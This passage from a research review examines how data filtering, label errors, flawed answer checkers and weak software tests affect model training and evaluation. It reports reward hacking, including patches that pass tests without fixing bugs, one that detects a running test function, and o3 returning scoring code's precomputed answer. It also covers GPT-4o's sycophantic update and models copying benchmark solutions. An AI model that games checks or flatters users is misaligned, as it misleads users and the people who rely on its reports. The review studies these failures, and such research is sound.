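A 1.2% error rate would be minor in ordinary supervised learning, where Rolnick and colleagues' image classifiers worked despite far higher error rates. Reinforcement learning can magnify the effect of such errors because it makes a rare behaviour common if that behaviour earns a high reward. At its peak, cheating appeared in 80–90% of attempts. Selecting fine-tuning examples by proxy reward does not exclude cheating, since a cheating example passes the tests. When Khalifa and colleagues selected examples by true reward instead, the inherited cheating disappeared.

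## Experiments on filtering, scale and bad pretraining data

Pretraining has no reward that could turn a rare bad example into frequent behaviour. A model learns to predict text roughly in proportion to how often it occurs, so a rare bad document should have little influence. But bad documents are common on the web, so developers usually discard most of the text they collect. Recent experiments test whether large models need this filtering.

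### From web crawl to training set

One standard pipeline comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a public test bed for comparing training sets. The pipeline starts with all the pages in Common Crawl before 2023, about 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. It extracts the text from each page's code, discards obvious junk using simple rules, and removes duplicates. A classifier then scores each remaining document for quality, and the pipeline keeps the top 10%.

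The classifier is a small model whose only inputs are words and pairs of words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the other half were examples of good text, taken from answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a random sample of this crawl survives each filter:

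| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | documents with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | documents that pass all of the above and some similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | the RefinedWeb documents left after deduplication and the quality classifier | 2.1% |

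The last filter leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the full crawl. The share is probably lower than in the sample because a larger collection contains more duplicates.

### The case for filtering at limited compute

Li and colleagues kept the model and training recipe the same and varied only the data. They scored models on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens, scored 41.0 when a quality classifier kept the top 10% of documents, 39.8 with the top 15% and 38.7 with the top 20%. The model scored 36.9 when trained on RefinedWeb, the best existing dataset they tested, which is not filtered by a quality classifier.

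They then trained a model of the same size on 2.6 trillion tokens. It correctly answered 64% of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but training it took 6.6 times as many arithmetic operations. This suggests that filtering helps a developer with a fixed budget train a better model.

The gain depends on the filter. In a comparison of seven methods on a smaller model, three gave lower scores than the basic rules alone, including one that kept the pages most likely to be linked to by other pages. The gain also depends on the examples of good text given to a classifier. Using Wikipedia for these examples led to a score of 35.7, below RefinedWeb's 36.9.

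Li and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of datasets changes with scale. Across ten datasets, scores from a model with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from a 7-billion-parameter model. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.98. This suggests that a filter that works well for small models also works well for larger ones. However, the supply of raw text in these tests grew along with the models. The 138-billion-token run could draw on 7.85 trillion raw tokens, and a filter that keeps 1.6% of them leaves about 124 billion. Even with the strictest filter, the run therefore had to repeat very little text.

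The largest developers, however, can run out of good web text, because the supply does not grow with their budgets. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3 8B. Once a run has used up the good text, the developer must either repeat it or add worse text.

### How the best filter loosens with compute

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained models to match images with captions, using either a full set of 128 million image-caption pairs or only the 10% whose captions fitted best. After 128 million training samples, the filtered data gave 7.5% higher accuracy, averaged over 18 tasks. After about 450 million samples, the unfiltered data gave higher accuracy.

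By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times. Goyal and colleagues model a pair's usefulness as halving after a fixed number of repetitions, so mediocre new pairs eventually become more useful than good pairs the model has seen many times. The best filter at a small budget kept the top 10–20% of pairs, while the best at the largest budget was the loosest, which kept 40%.

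Repetition is not the only reason for a looser filter. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, compared filters on language models that saw each document at most once. They ranked documents by similarity to the practice questions of ten benchmarks, then trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the text. The top 3% was best below about 10²¹ operations, the top 10% at around 10²², and the top 30% beyond 10²³, a point they reached by extrapolation. They summarise the trend as

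best percentage to keep = 0.00004 × (operations)^0.25

Under this rule, a developer should keep twice as much text for every 16-fold increase in compute. If the rule held indefinitely, the share of text kept would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs at around 5 × 10²⁶. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that the curve may bend at extreme scales, so this extrapolation does not establish that frontier developers would already be better off without the filter. Their "100%" was also a collection that had already been cleaned and deduplicated, not raw web text.

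The shift towards looser filters was much slower when model size stayed fixed and only training time increased. This suggests that larger models in particular can learn from noisier text. It is the clearest sign so far that scale can reduce the effect of a flaw in the data, although all the text in this experiment had passed some filter.

### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues removed the filters entirely. They asked which dataset gives the best model when compute is unlimited, so they varied model size and training time until performance levelled off or they ran out of compute. Training on all of Common Crawl would take far too much compute, so they drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many passes over the same text.

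The experiments measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. The loss was averaged over three collections of fairly clean text, including one of educational web pages and one of synthetic articles, so a model trained on junk was not rewarded for predicting junk.

The experiments on the smallest pool compared raw text with all five filters in the table. The 15-million-parameter model did worse when trained on raw text than on four of the filtered versions, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, raw text eventually gave better results than every filter, and it did so sooner as models grew. The best result came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text. Scores on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed the same trends.

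The small pool puts strict filters at a disadvantage. DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 14 million of the pool's 670 million tokens, which is very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, about seven times as many as the filter keeps from the pool. Training on the raw pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. This makes the result more convincing, but the model trained on filtered text still saw the same text many times. The comparison therefore shows that adding bad text can help more than repeating good text, but doesn't show that bad text is better than new good text.

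### The estimate for all of Common Crawl

Filtering keeps its advantage for longer on larger pools, because they contain more good text to use up. Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with RefinedWeb alone on these pools. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text took the lead after roughly one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, it never took the lead on the largest pool. Since very long training can make a model worse, a model that is too small for its pool may never benefit from the raw text.

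They extrapolated from these crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for raw text to outperform filtered text with the full 240 trillion tokens. Compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, so they needed one more assumption to set the balance between parameters and training tokens. They tried 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from a recent large model, and separately four passes over the data. Both assumptions gave about 10³⁰ operations.

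The agreement is less reassuring because the two assumptions imply different models at 10³⁰ operations. The first implies about 17 trillion parameters and around 40 passes over the whole crawl, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters and four passes. Both also require extrapolating from pools at least 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl. The estimate is 2,000 times the compute of today's largest runs and ten times the level projected for 2030 in a forecast cited by Mohri and colleagues, so their results favour some filtering for now.

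It also concerns only RefinedWeb. Nobody has shown whether or when the full crawl would beat the stricter DCLM-Baseline or a better future filter.

### Random strings and shuffled words

If large models can use web junk, they might also tolerate worse data. Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to the 670-million-token pool. One was strings of words drawn at random from 10,000 invented nonsense words, and the other was new web documents with their words shuffled.

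Random strings and shuffled documents both harmed the smallest model, whatever the amount, but the harm shrank as models grew. With random strings, larger models came close to their performance on the original pool. With shuffled documents, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than on the original pool, even when there was several times as much junk as original data. It did not do better with the largest amount, eight times the pool, but its performance was still improving when training stopped.

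Random strings contain nothing to learn, so scale only removed the harm they caused. Shuffled documents retain some information. Shuffling the words in "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can learn that they are related.

A further measurement shows how large models avoid the harm. A model trained with shuffled documents was better at predicting ordinary web text overall, but not at predicting the first word of a document. No earlier words show whether the document is shuffled, so the model's prediction has to allow for both possibilities. A few words later, the model can distinguish the two kinds of text, and they no longer interfere.

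### Why a larger model can absorb junk

Mohri and colleagues explain this with one of the simplest possible neural networks. The network predicts a list of numbers y by multiplying an input x by a matrix, and the matrix has limited rank r, which means that it can represent only r independent patterns. The data come from several tasks, such as "predict good text" and "predict junk", whose inputs never overlap. The lowest error the network can achieve is

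σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

The σ² terms, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much each pattern contributes to the data. The network learns the r patterns that contribute most and loses the rest.

Suppose that 20% of the data are good text and 80% are junk, and that each has one pattern of equal strength, unrelated to the other. The σ² terms are then 0.2 for good text and 0.8 for junk. A network of rank 1 reduces its error most by learning the junk pattern, so it learns nothing about good text. If the junk is filtered out, it learns the good pattern in full. A network of rank 2 learns both patterns and predicts good text as well as it would have without the junk, so filtering doesn't help.

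This matches the experiments with small and large models. It does not explain why bad text can help, because it assumes that junk is useless for predicting good text. It also assumes that data is unlimited and that every input reveals which task it belongs to. The argument for training on everything fails without the assumption about inputs.

### False statements that look like good text

A model can recognise scrambled text within a few words, but it may not be able to recognise a confident false statement. Suppose that 80% of relevant documents give Paris as the capital of France and 20% give Copenhagen, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. The best prediction then assigns Copenhagen a probability of 20%, and a larger model will only learn that probability more precisely. Mohri and colleagues expect such data to do real harm, and this is the most important limit on their conclusion.

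A falsehood that many pages repeat is a systematic error, not a random one, so more text of the same kind will not remove it.

In a second theoretical model, Mohri and colleagues treat a prediction as a vote among similar training examples. A filter then improves the prediction exactly when it keeps correct examples at a higher rate than incorrect ones. In the Copenhagen example, a filter that keeps half of the true statements and half of the false ones leaves the false share at 20%. A filter that keeps half of the true statements but only a tenth of the false ones reduces it to about 5%. A filter that selects only for spelling and style may keep true and false statements at similar rates.

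A search of the crawl for documents related to MMLU questions gave an estimate of how common such falsehoods are. GPT-5 mini judged whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most documents were unrelated or took no side. Among those that took a side, between 6% and 8% contradicted the correct answer in astronomy, college biology and medical genetics, and none did in world religions.

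These figures suggest that the web is mostly right about textbook facts. They probably don't apply to disputed subjects, or to subjects where someone profits from a false answer. Mohri and colleagues call the study very brief. They chose subjects with rare keywords, which made relevant documents easy to find.

They name several other limits. Their crawl predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text, and their small pools contain few duplicates. They tested only one standard type of model, without later training stages and without changing the mix of data during training. Any of these could make filtering more valuable than their experiments suggest.

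### The filter as a flawed objective

A quality classifier scores documents by their resemblance to a set of examples, which is a proxy for what the developer wants, text that produces a good model. A stricter filter puts more optimisation pressure on this proxy. Keeping the top 10% of documents by score gives a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, between the filtered and unfiltered text. Keeping the top 2% raises it to about 3.9 nats.

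Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, showed that filtering too strictly by an imperfect measure of quality can make a model worse. He imitated the filter used for GPT-3, an early large language model, with a classifier that gives higher scores to pages resembling those that Reddit users had linked to. He varied its strictness so that it discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each setting. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Every model had the same amount of text, so repetition cannot explain the fall.

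Gao attributes the fall to regressional Goodhart, but the independent noise behind that effect can only shrink the benefit of selection, not reverse it. His follow-up suggests a systematic error instead, with the filter removing good text that was unlike the kind it favoured. He trained a second classifier to recognise text resembling books, which are unlike most junk. If the filter favoured quality in general, the share of book-like text should have risen as the filter became stricter. It stayed level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier.

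GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their documents, more than Gao did at his strictest setting. But the point at which stricter filtering stops helping depends on the classifier. In the *DataComp-LM* tests, the strictest of the three cut-offs still worked best, although that classifier was trained on different examples and applied after basic rules had removed most junk.

### What quality classifiers select

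In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier finds web text that resembles developers' high-quality examples, as developers often assume. They used 350-million-parameter models and several sets of examples. Stricter filtering usually improved accuracy on a test of school science questions. But for most sets of examples, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the examples, sometimes worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

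The reason lies in what a classifier learns. Ideally, its score rises with the ratio

how common a document is among the examples ÷ how common it is on the web

Suppose one type of document makes up 30% of the examples and 10% of the web, a ratio of 3. Another makes up 5% of the examples and 0.5% of the web, a ratio of 10. A strict filter keeps only the second type, although the first is six times as common among the examples, because the classifier's score depends on how rare a type is on the web as well as how common it is among the examples.

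Filtering out examples that resemble ordinary web pages is useful because they tend to be the weaker ones. In one test, Nait Saada and colleagues built a reference set large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web text selected by a classifier that used the set as its examples reached 53.8%. A flawed proxy can therefore give a better result than the target it was meant to imitate. The researchers conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and advise against searching for a tiny "golden" subset.

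They also doubt that the scores measure general quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, they argue, training on it should sometimes improve predictions even on the dirtier one, because clean text is easier to learn from. They found this pattern when they made text dirtier by scrambling documents, but not when they ranked text by classifier score, which seemed to reflect style and subject matter instead.

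Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, show directly that style affects classifier scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tested, from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5 on the most robust one. Between 5% and 7% of documents passed the usual cut-off only after rewriting. Anyone who publishes on the web could exploit this error by imitating the style.

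Part of the problem comes from the classifiers' training labels, which a language model generates. Human raters scored documents 0.77 points lower on average than the labelling model did. However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary documents.

### Benchmarks as the target

Developers judge filters by benchmark scores, which adds another proxy. Mizrahi and colleagues trained a model on text selected to resemble ten benchmarks. It got the best average score on them, 66.5 against 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline, but on 39 other benchmarks it scored 44.2 against DCLM-Baseline's 46.3. When they selected text to resemble the broader set of 39 instead, the model scored 46.4 on that set and matched DCLM-Baseline on the original ten.

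Filters can also raise scores by selecting leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes an experiment that hid benchmark questions in a large body of web text. The DCLM classifier ranked them so highly that keeping the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times more common in training. Leakage does not seem to explain the main *DataComp-LM* results. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with two major benchmarks, scores on both rose slightly.

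Scale does not correct any of these biases in the classifier, but it helps indirectly. Larger models do better with looser filters, which optimise the proxy less strongly.

### Toxic text

In the experiments so far, bad text means text that makes a model less capable. Toxic or hazardous text raises a different concern, because a model may learn it too well, and low loss is then not reassuring.

Some researchers argue that developers should leave toxic text in pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues argue that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations, which make toxic behaviour easier to remove in later training. Rathi and Radford report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that this and related work found that removing toxic text makes a model less toxic at first, but also worse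 at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond well to toxic requests.

On this account, the later training, rather than scale, compensates for the flaw. The argument depends on the developer controlling that training, so it is much weaker for a model whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

### Hazardous knowledge

Later training deals less reliably with dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about it, but the knowledge remains and further training can bring it out. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, removed documents on such subjects from the pretraining data. Rathi and Radford report that the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter model was ten times as resistant to retraining as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Filtering did not help when someone supplied the missing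 information in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford asked how such filtering changes with scale. They used medicine as a harmless substitute because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving related knowledge such as biology, and compared discarding whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens within each document.

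Filtering became more effective as models grew. The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. For the largest model trained with whole documents removed, the factor was about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine did not noticeably fall.

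This result is compatible with the one for low-quality text, where larger models needed less filtering, although it looks like the opposite. The filtering had different goals, but in both cases a larger model learns more from the text that a filter would remove. This helps when the text contains useful information in poor form, but it also means that an unfiltered model learns more hazardous knowledge as it grows.

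Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The work on toxic text might suggest instead that filtering makes models harder to control. Rathi and Radford suggest that their filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic text often uses ordinary words in a harmful way. This kind of control is coarse, because the filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

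### Mistakes in a safety filter

A safety filter can miss data it should remove or remove data it should keep, and scale affects these two mistakes differently. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's decisions, so that it missed some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A quality filter can let through a lot of junk without much harm to a large model, but a safety filter has to catch nearly everything.

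A developer with a poor classifier can remove all text that might be hazardous. This also removes much harmless text and makes small models worse at other subjects. Larger models recovered more of that loss because they could learn those subjects from the remaining text. More compute can therefore partly make up for harmless text removed by mistake, but not for hazardous text left in.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend may reverse in models much larger than theirs, because such models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model barely grows with the model's size.

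## Evidence from audits and deployed systems

In the experiments discussed so far, researchers deliberately introduced many of the errors so they could compare training with and without them. Auditors look for unintentional errors in the tests, answer checkers and training data that developers actually use. An audit can show how common such errors are, but rarely how much harm they did, because developers seldom retrain the same model on corrected data. Harm is even harder to assess in deployed systems, because usually nobody has measured the true reward.

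### Wrong labels in standard tests

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest test sets, where only a sample was judged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, which was the case for 51% of the flagged examples. The estimated error rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches.

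These rates are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged examples. The workers found errors in 5.8% of ImageNet images. When experts also checked a sample of unflagged images, the estimate rose to nearly 20%, although over half of the extra cases were images that fitted more than one label.

Correcting the label errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but on the mislabelled images alone the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. The larger networks had apparently learned the annotators' habits along with the task. Burns and colleagues found the opposite in language models, where larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

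Part of the reversal may come from the method. The proposed corrections for ImageNet were predictions from the network ResNet-50 that the workers then confirmed, which favours networks that resemble it. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. Northcutt and colleagues suggest either that larger networks fit systematic errors more closely, or that researchers spent years choosing designs by their scores on a flawed test. In the second case, the researchers over-optimised the proxy. The study tested only finished models, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

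Later audits found similar error rates in the exam-style tests used for language models. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and notes that wrong answer keys cap scores on an Arabic counterpart at about 96%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 medical questions, most of them chosen because leading models disagreed on them or every model had missed them. Removing the 125 questions with confirmed problems raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. Errors of this size seem to distort absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

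Auditors increasingly use models to find the errors, but several models can make the same mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Another model then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources. It judged the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653, so the answer the models agreed on was usually wrong.

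Errors in preference data are harder to define, because no answer key exists. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and flagged 450 of its 8,552 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of these as errors, but the count fell to 118 when at least two of three models had to agree, and to 38 when all three did. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traces wrong labels that newer benchmarks inherited from older ones, and warns that they also end up in the training data of reward models.

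### Checkers that reject right answers

Audits of answer checkers bear more directly on training, because the checker supplies the reward. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites is certainly wrong, so the audit needed no human judges. Across 307,420 verdicts, four checkers accepted very different shares of the equivalent answers:

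| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text matcher that tidies formatting | 95.2% | spacing and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | crashes that produced no verdict (all failures) |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | spacing and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | spacing and punctuation (74%) |

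The last two rows show the same software with different settings, and the two versions gave different verdicts on half of the answers. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle, so the rows cover somewhat different sets of answers. The second checker also had a flaw that favoured the policy. It allowed a relative error of one in 10,000, so when the right answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one.

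These percentages are not error rates for training, because a real policy doesn't produce each kind of rewrite equally often. Policies can also adapt. Egashira and colleagues' models adapted to a checker that rejected a common format, and a policy should learn to leave out a full stop just as easily. The percentages do show that a published mathematics score depends partly on settings that papers rarely report.

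*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured wrongful rejections of answers written by a model. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted each of over 250,000 problems four times, and a widely used checker rejected 226,000 properly formatted answers. Two language models re-examined these and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was a difference in language, for instance where the answer key or the model's answer contained ordinary words, followed by formatting and notation.

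The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right. The share of all right answers that the checker rejected can be much lower. For example, if a checker accepts 900 answers, all of them right, and rejects 100, of which 38 are right, it has rejected only about 4% of the right answers.

Xu and colleagues also examined the checker during training on hard problems. Early in training, it marked every attempt wrong for about 50% of problems, whereas the language models did so for only 35%. Since GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, the checker was discarding some of the most useful problems. Unlike most audits, this one included a comparison run, mentioned earlier, in which correcting the rejections brought a small gain.

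Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates for checkers come from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a policy's outputs change as it learns. In one study they cite, a checker without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. An audit done before training may therefore miss the errors that matter most later.

### Software tests that accept wrong fixes

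Tests check the solutions to programming tasks, and the usual worry is that they accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one if its change to the code, called a patch, passes the project's tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that 22.4% of sampled tasks accept a known-wrong patch. An early version of the paper gave 28.5%, and that figure has circulated widely, including in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

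For each of 49 tasks, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan initially counted 14 tasks as exploitable, but for three of them the only passing patches were the correct fix or equivalent to it, which left 11. One genuine exploit skipped the fix whenever it detected that a particular test function was running.

A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded far more often. It produced patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on 57.8% of tasks, or 32.0% when it could not see part of that fix. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong, and the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the problem description on only 21.8% of tasks. The rate therefore depends on the attacker and the definition of "wrong" as well as on the tests. The sample also came from only two of the benchmark's twelve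 projects.

How often models exploit such gaps without being asked to is a separate matter. Rajan examined patches that had passed their tests and so entered public training data or leaderboards, and had models judge which ones were wrong:

| Passing patches | Number checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B | 873 | 6.9% |
| Training data for R2EGym-32B | 485 | 5.4% |
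| Open-SWE-Traces, from Nvidia | 384 | 2.3% |
| Leaderboard entries on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark | 1,344 | 0.9% |

These rates are far below the attack rates, which fits the idea that a loophole matters only if the policy reaches it. They still may not be negligible, given how few cheating examples preceded the collapses in the *Countdown-Code* experiments. However, many of the wrong patches are merely incomplete, and Rajan makes no claim about what training on them does. The counts are conservative, since only a few probes tested each patch.

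The same audit gives evidence on whether models can repair the tests. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, and 61.9% of those with a clear result rejected the correct fix. A model acting as judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version of the process kept only tests that accepted the correct fix and rejected the wrong patch, and it produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches. Model-written repairs can evidently work at scale, but only with a check that doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

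### Software tests that reject right fixes

OpenAI found the opposite error in the same benchmark, where some tests reject valid solutions. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample included only tasks that o3 struggled with. The flawed tasks they found make up about 16% of the benchmark. In one flawed task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so most valid solutions fail.

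The benchmark's tasks had also leaked into training data. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling the release notes of the software it was fixing. A higher score on tasks with badly written tests can therefore reflect memorised training data rather than skill.

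OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Frontier models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix. The Decoder reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, and that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

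### A health programme that predicted cost

A target can be wrong even if every label is accurate. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm predicts what a patient will cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients in the hospital system who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

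At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but one has poor access and receives only $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost gives them scores of 10,000 and 7,000. More data or a larger model would reproduce that gap more precisely. Checking accuracy by race would not have revealed a problem either, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out.

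Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by simulating a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. HealthExec reports that this cut the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. Changing the target therefore removed most of a bias that fitting the old target more closely would have preserved.

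The auditors had health records as well as bills, so they came closer to measuring the true objective than most studies of deployed systems. Diagnoses are still a proxy, and people with poor access to care probably receive fewer of them. The results also come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises. They show which patients would have been selected, but the audit did not measure whose health would have improved as a result.

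### A chatbot update that users liked too much

A chatbot trained on its users' approval can change its behaviour to exploit flaws in that objective, which nothing did in the health case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Wang and colleagues put sycophancy in the most common class of reward hacking, where training amplifies surface features that tend to earn approval.

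OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the frank answer has the higher combined score, 0.66 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62. The order changes once the weight passes one third, although neither reward has changed.

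OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that trial was a poor check on the reward, because both were based on what users liked. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called that decision wrong.

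The explanation is less certain than the failure. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI reported no run that removed only the user ratings, so its account can't establish how much of the sycophancy came from them.

### Reward hacking by frontier models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a more deliberate kind of exploitation in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). It found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. In one attempt to write a faster program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it. METR suggested that o3 cheated more often on the research tasks because it could see the scoring code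 there.

o3 answered no all ten times METR asked it whether this sort of behaviour matched what the user wanted, so better instructions about the goal might not have helped. METR evaluated the model but had no access to its training, so it could only infer that training had rewarded similar tricks.

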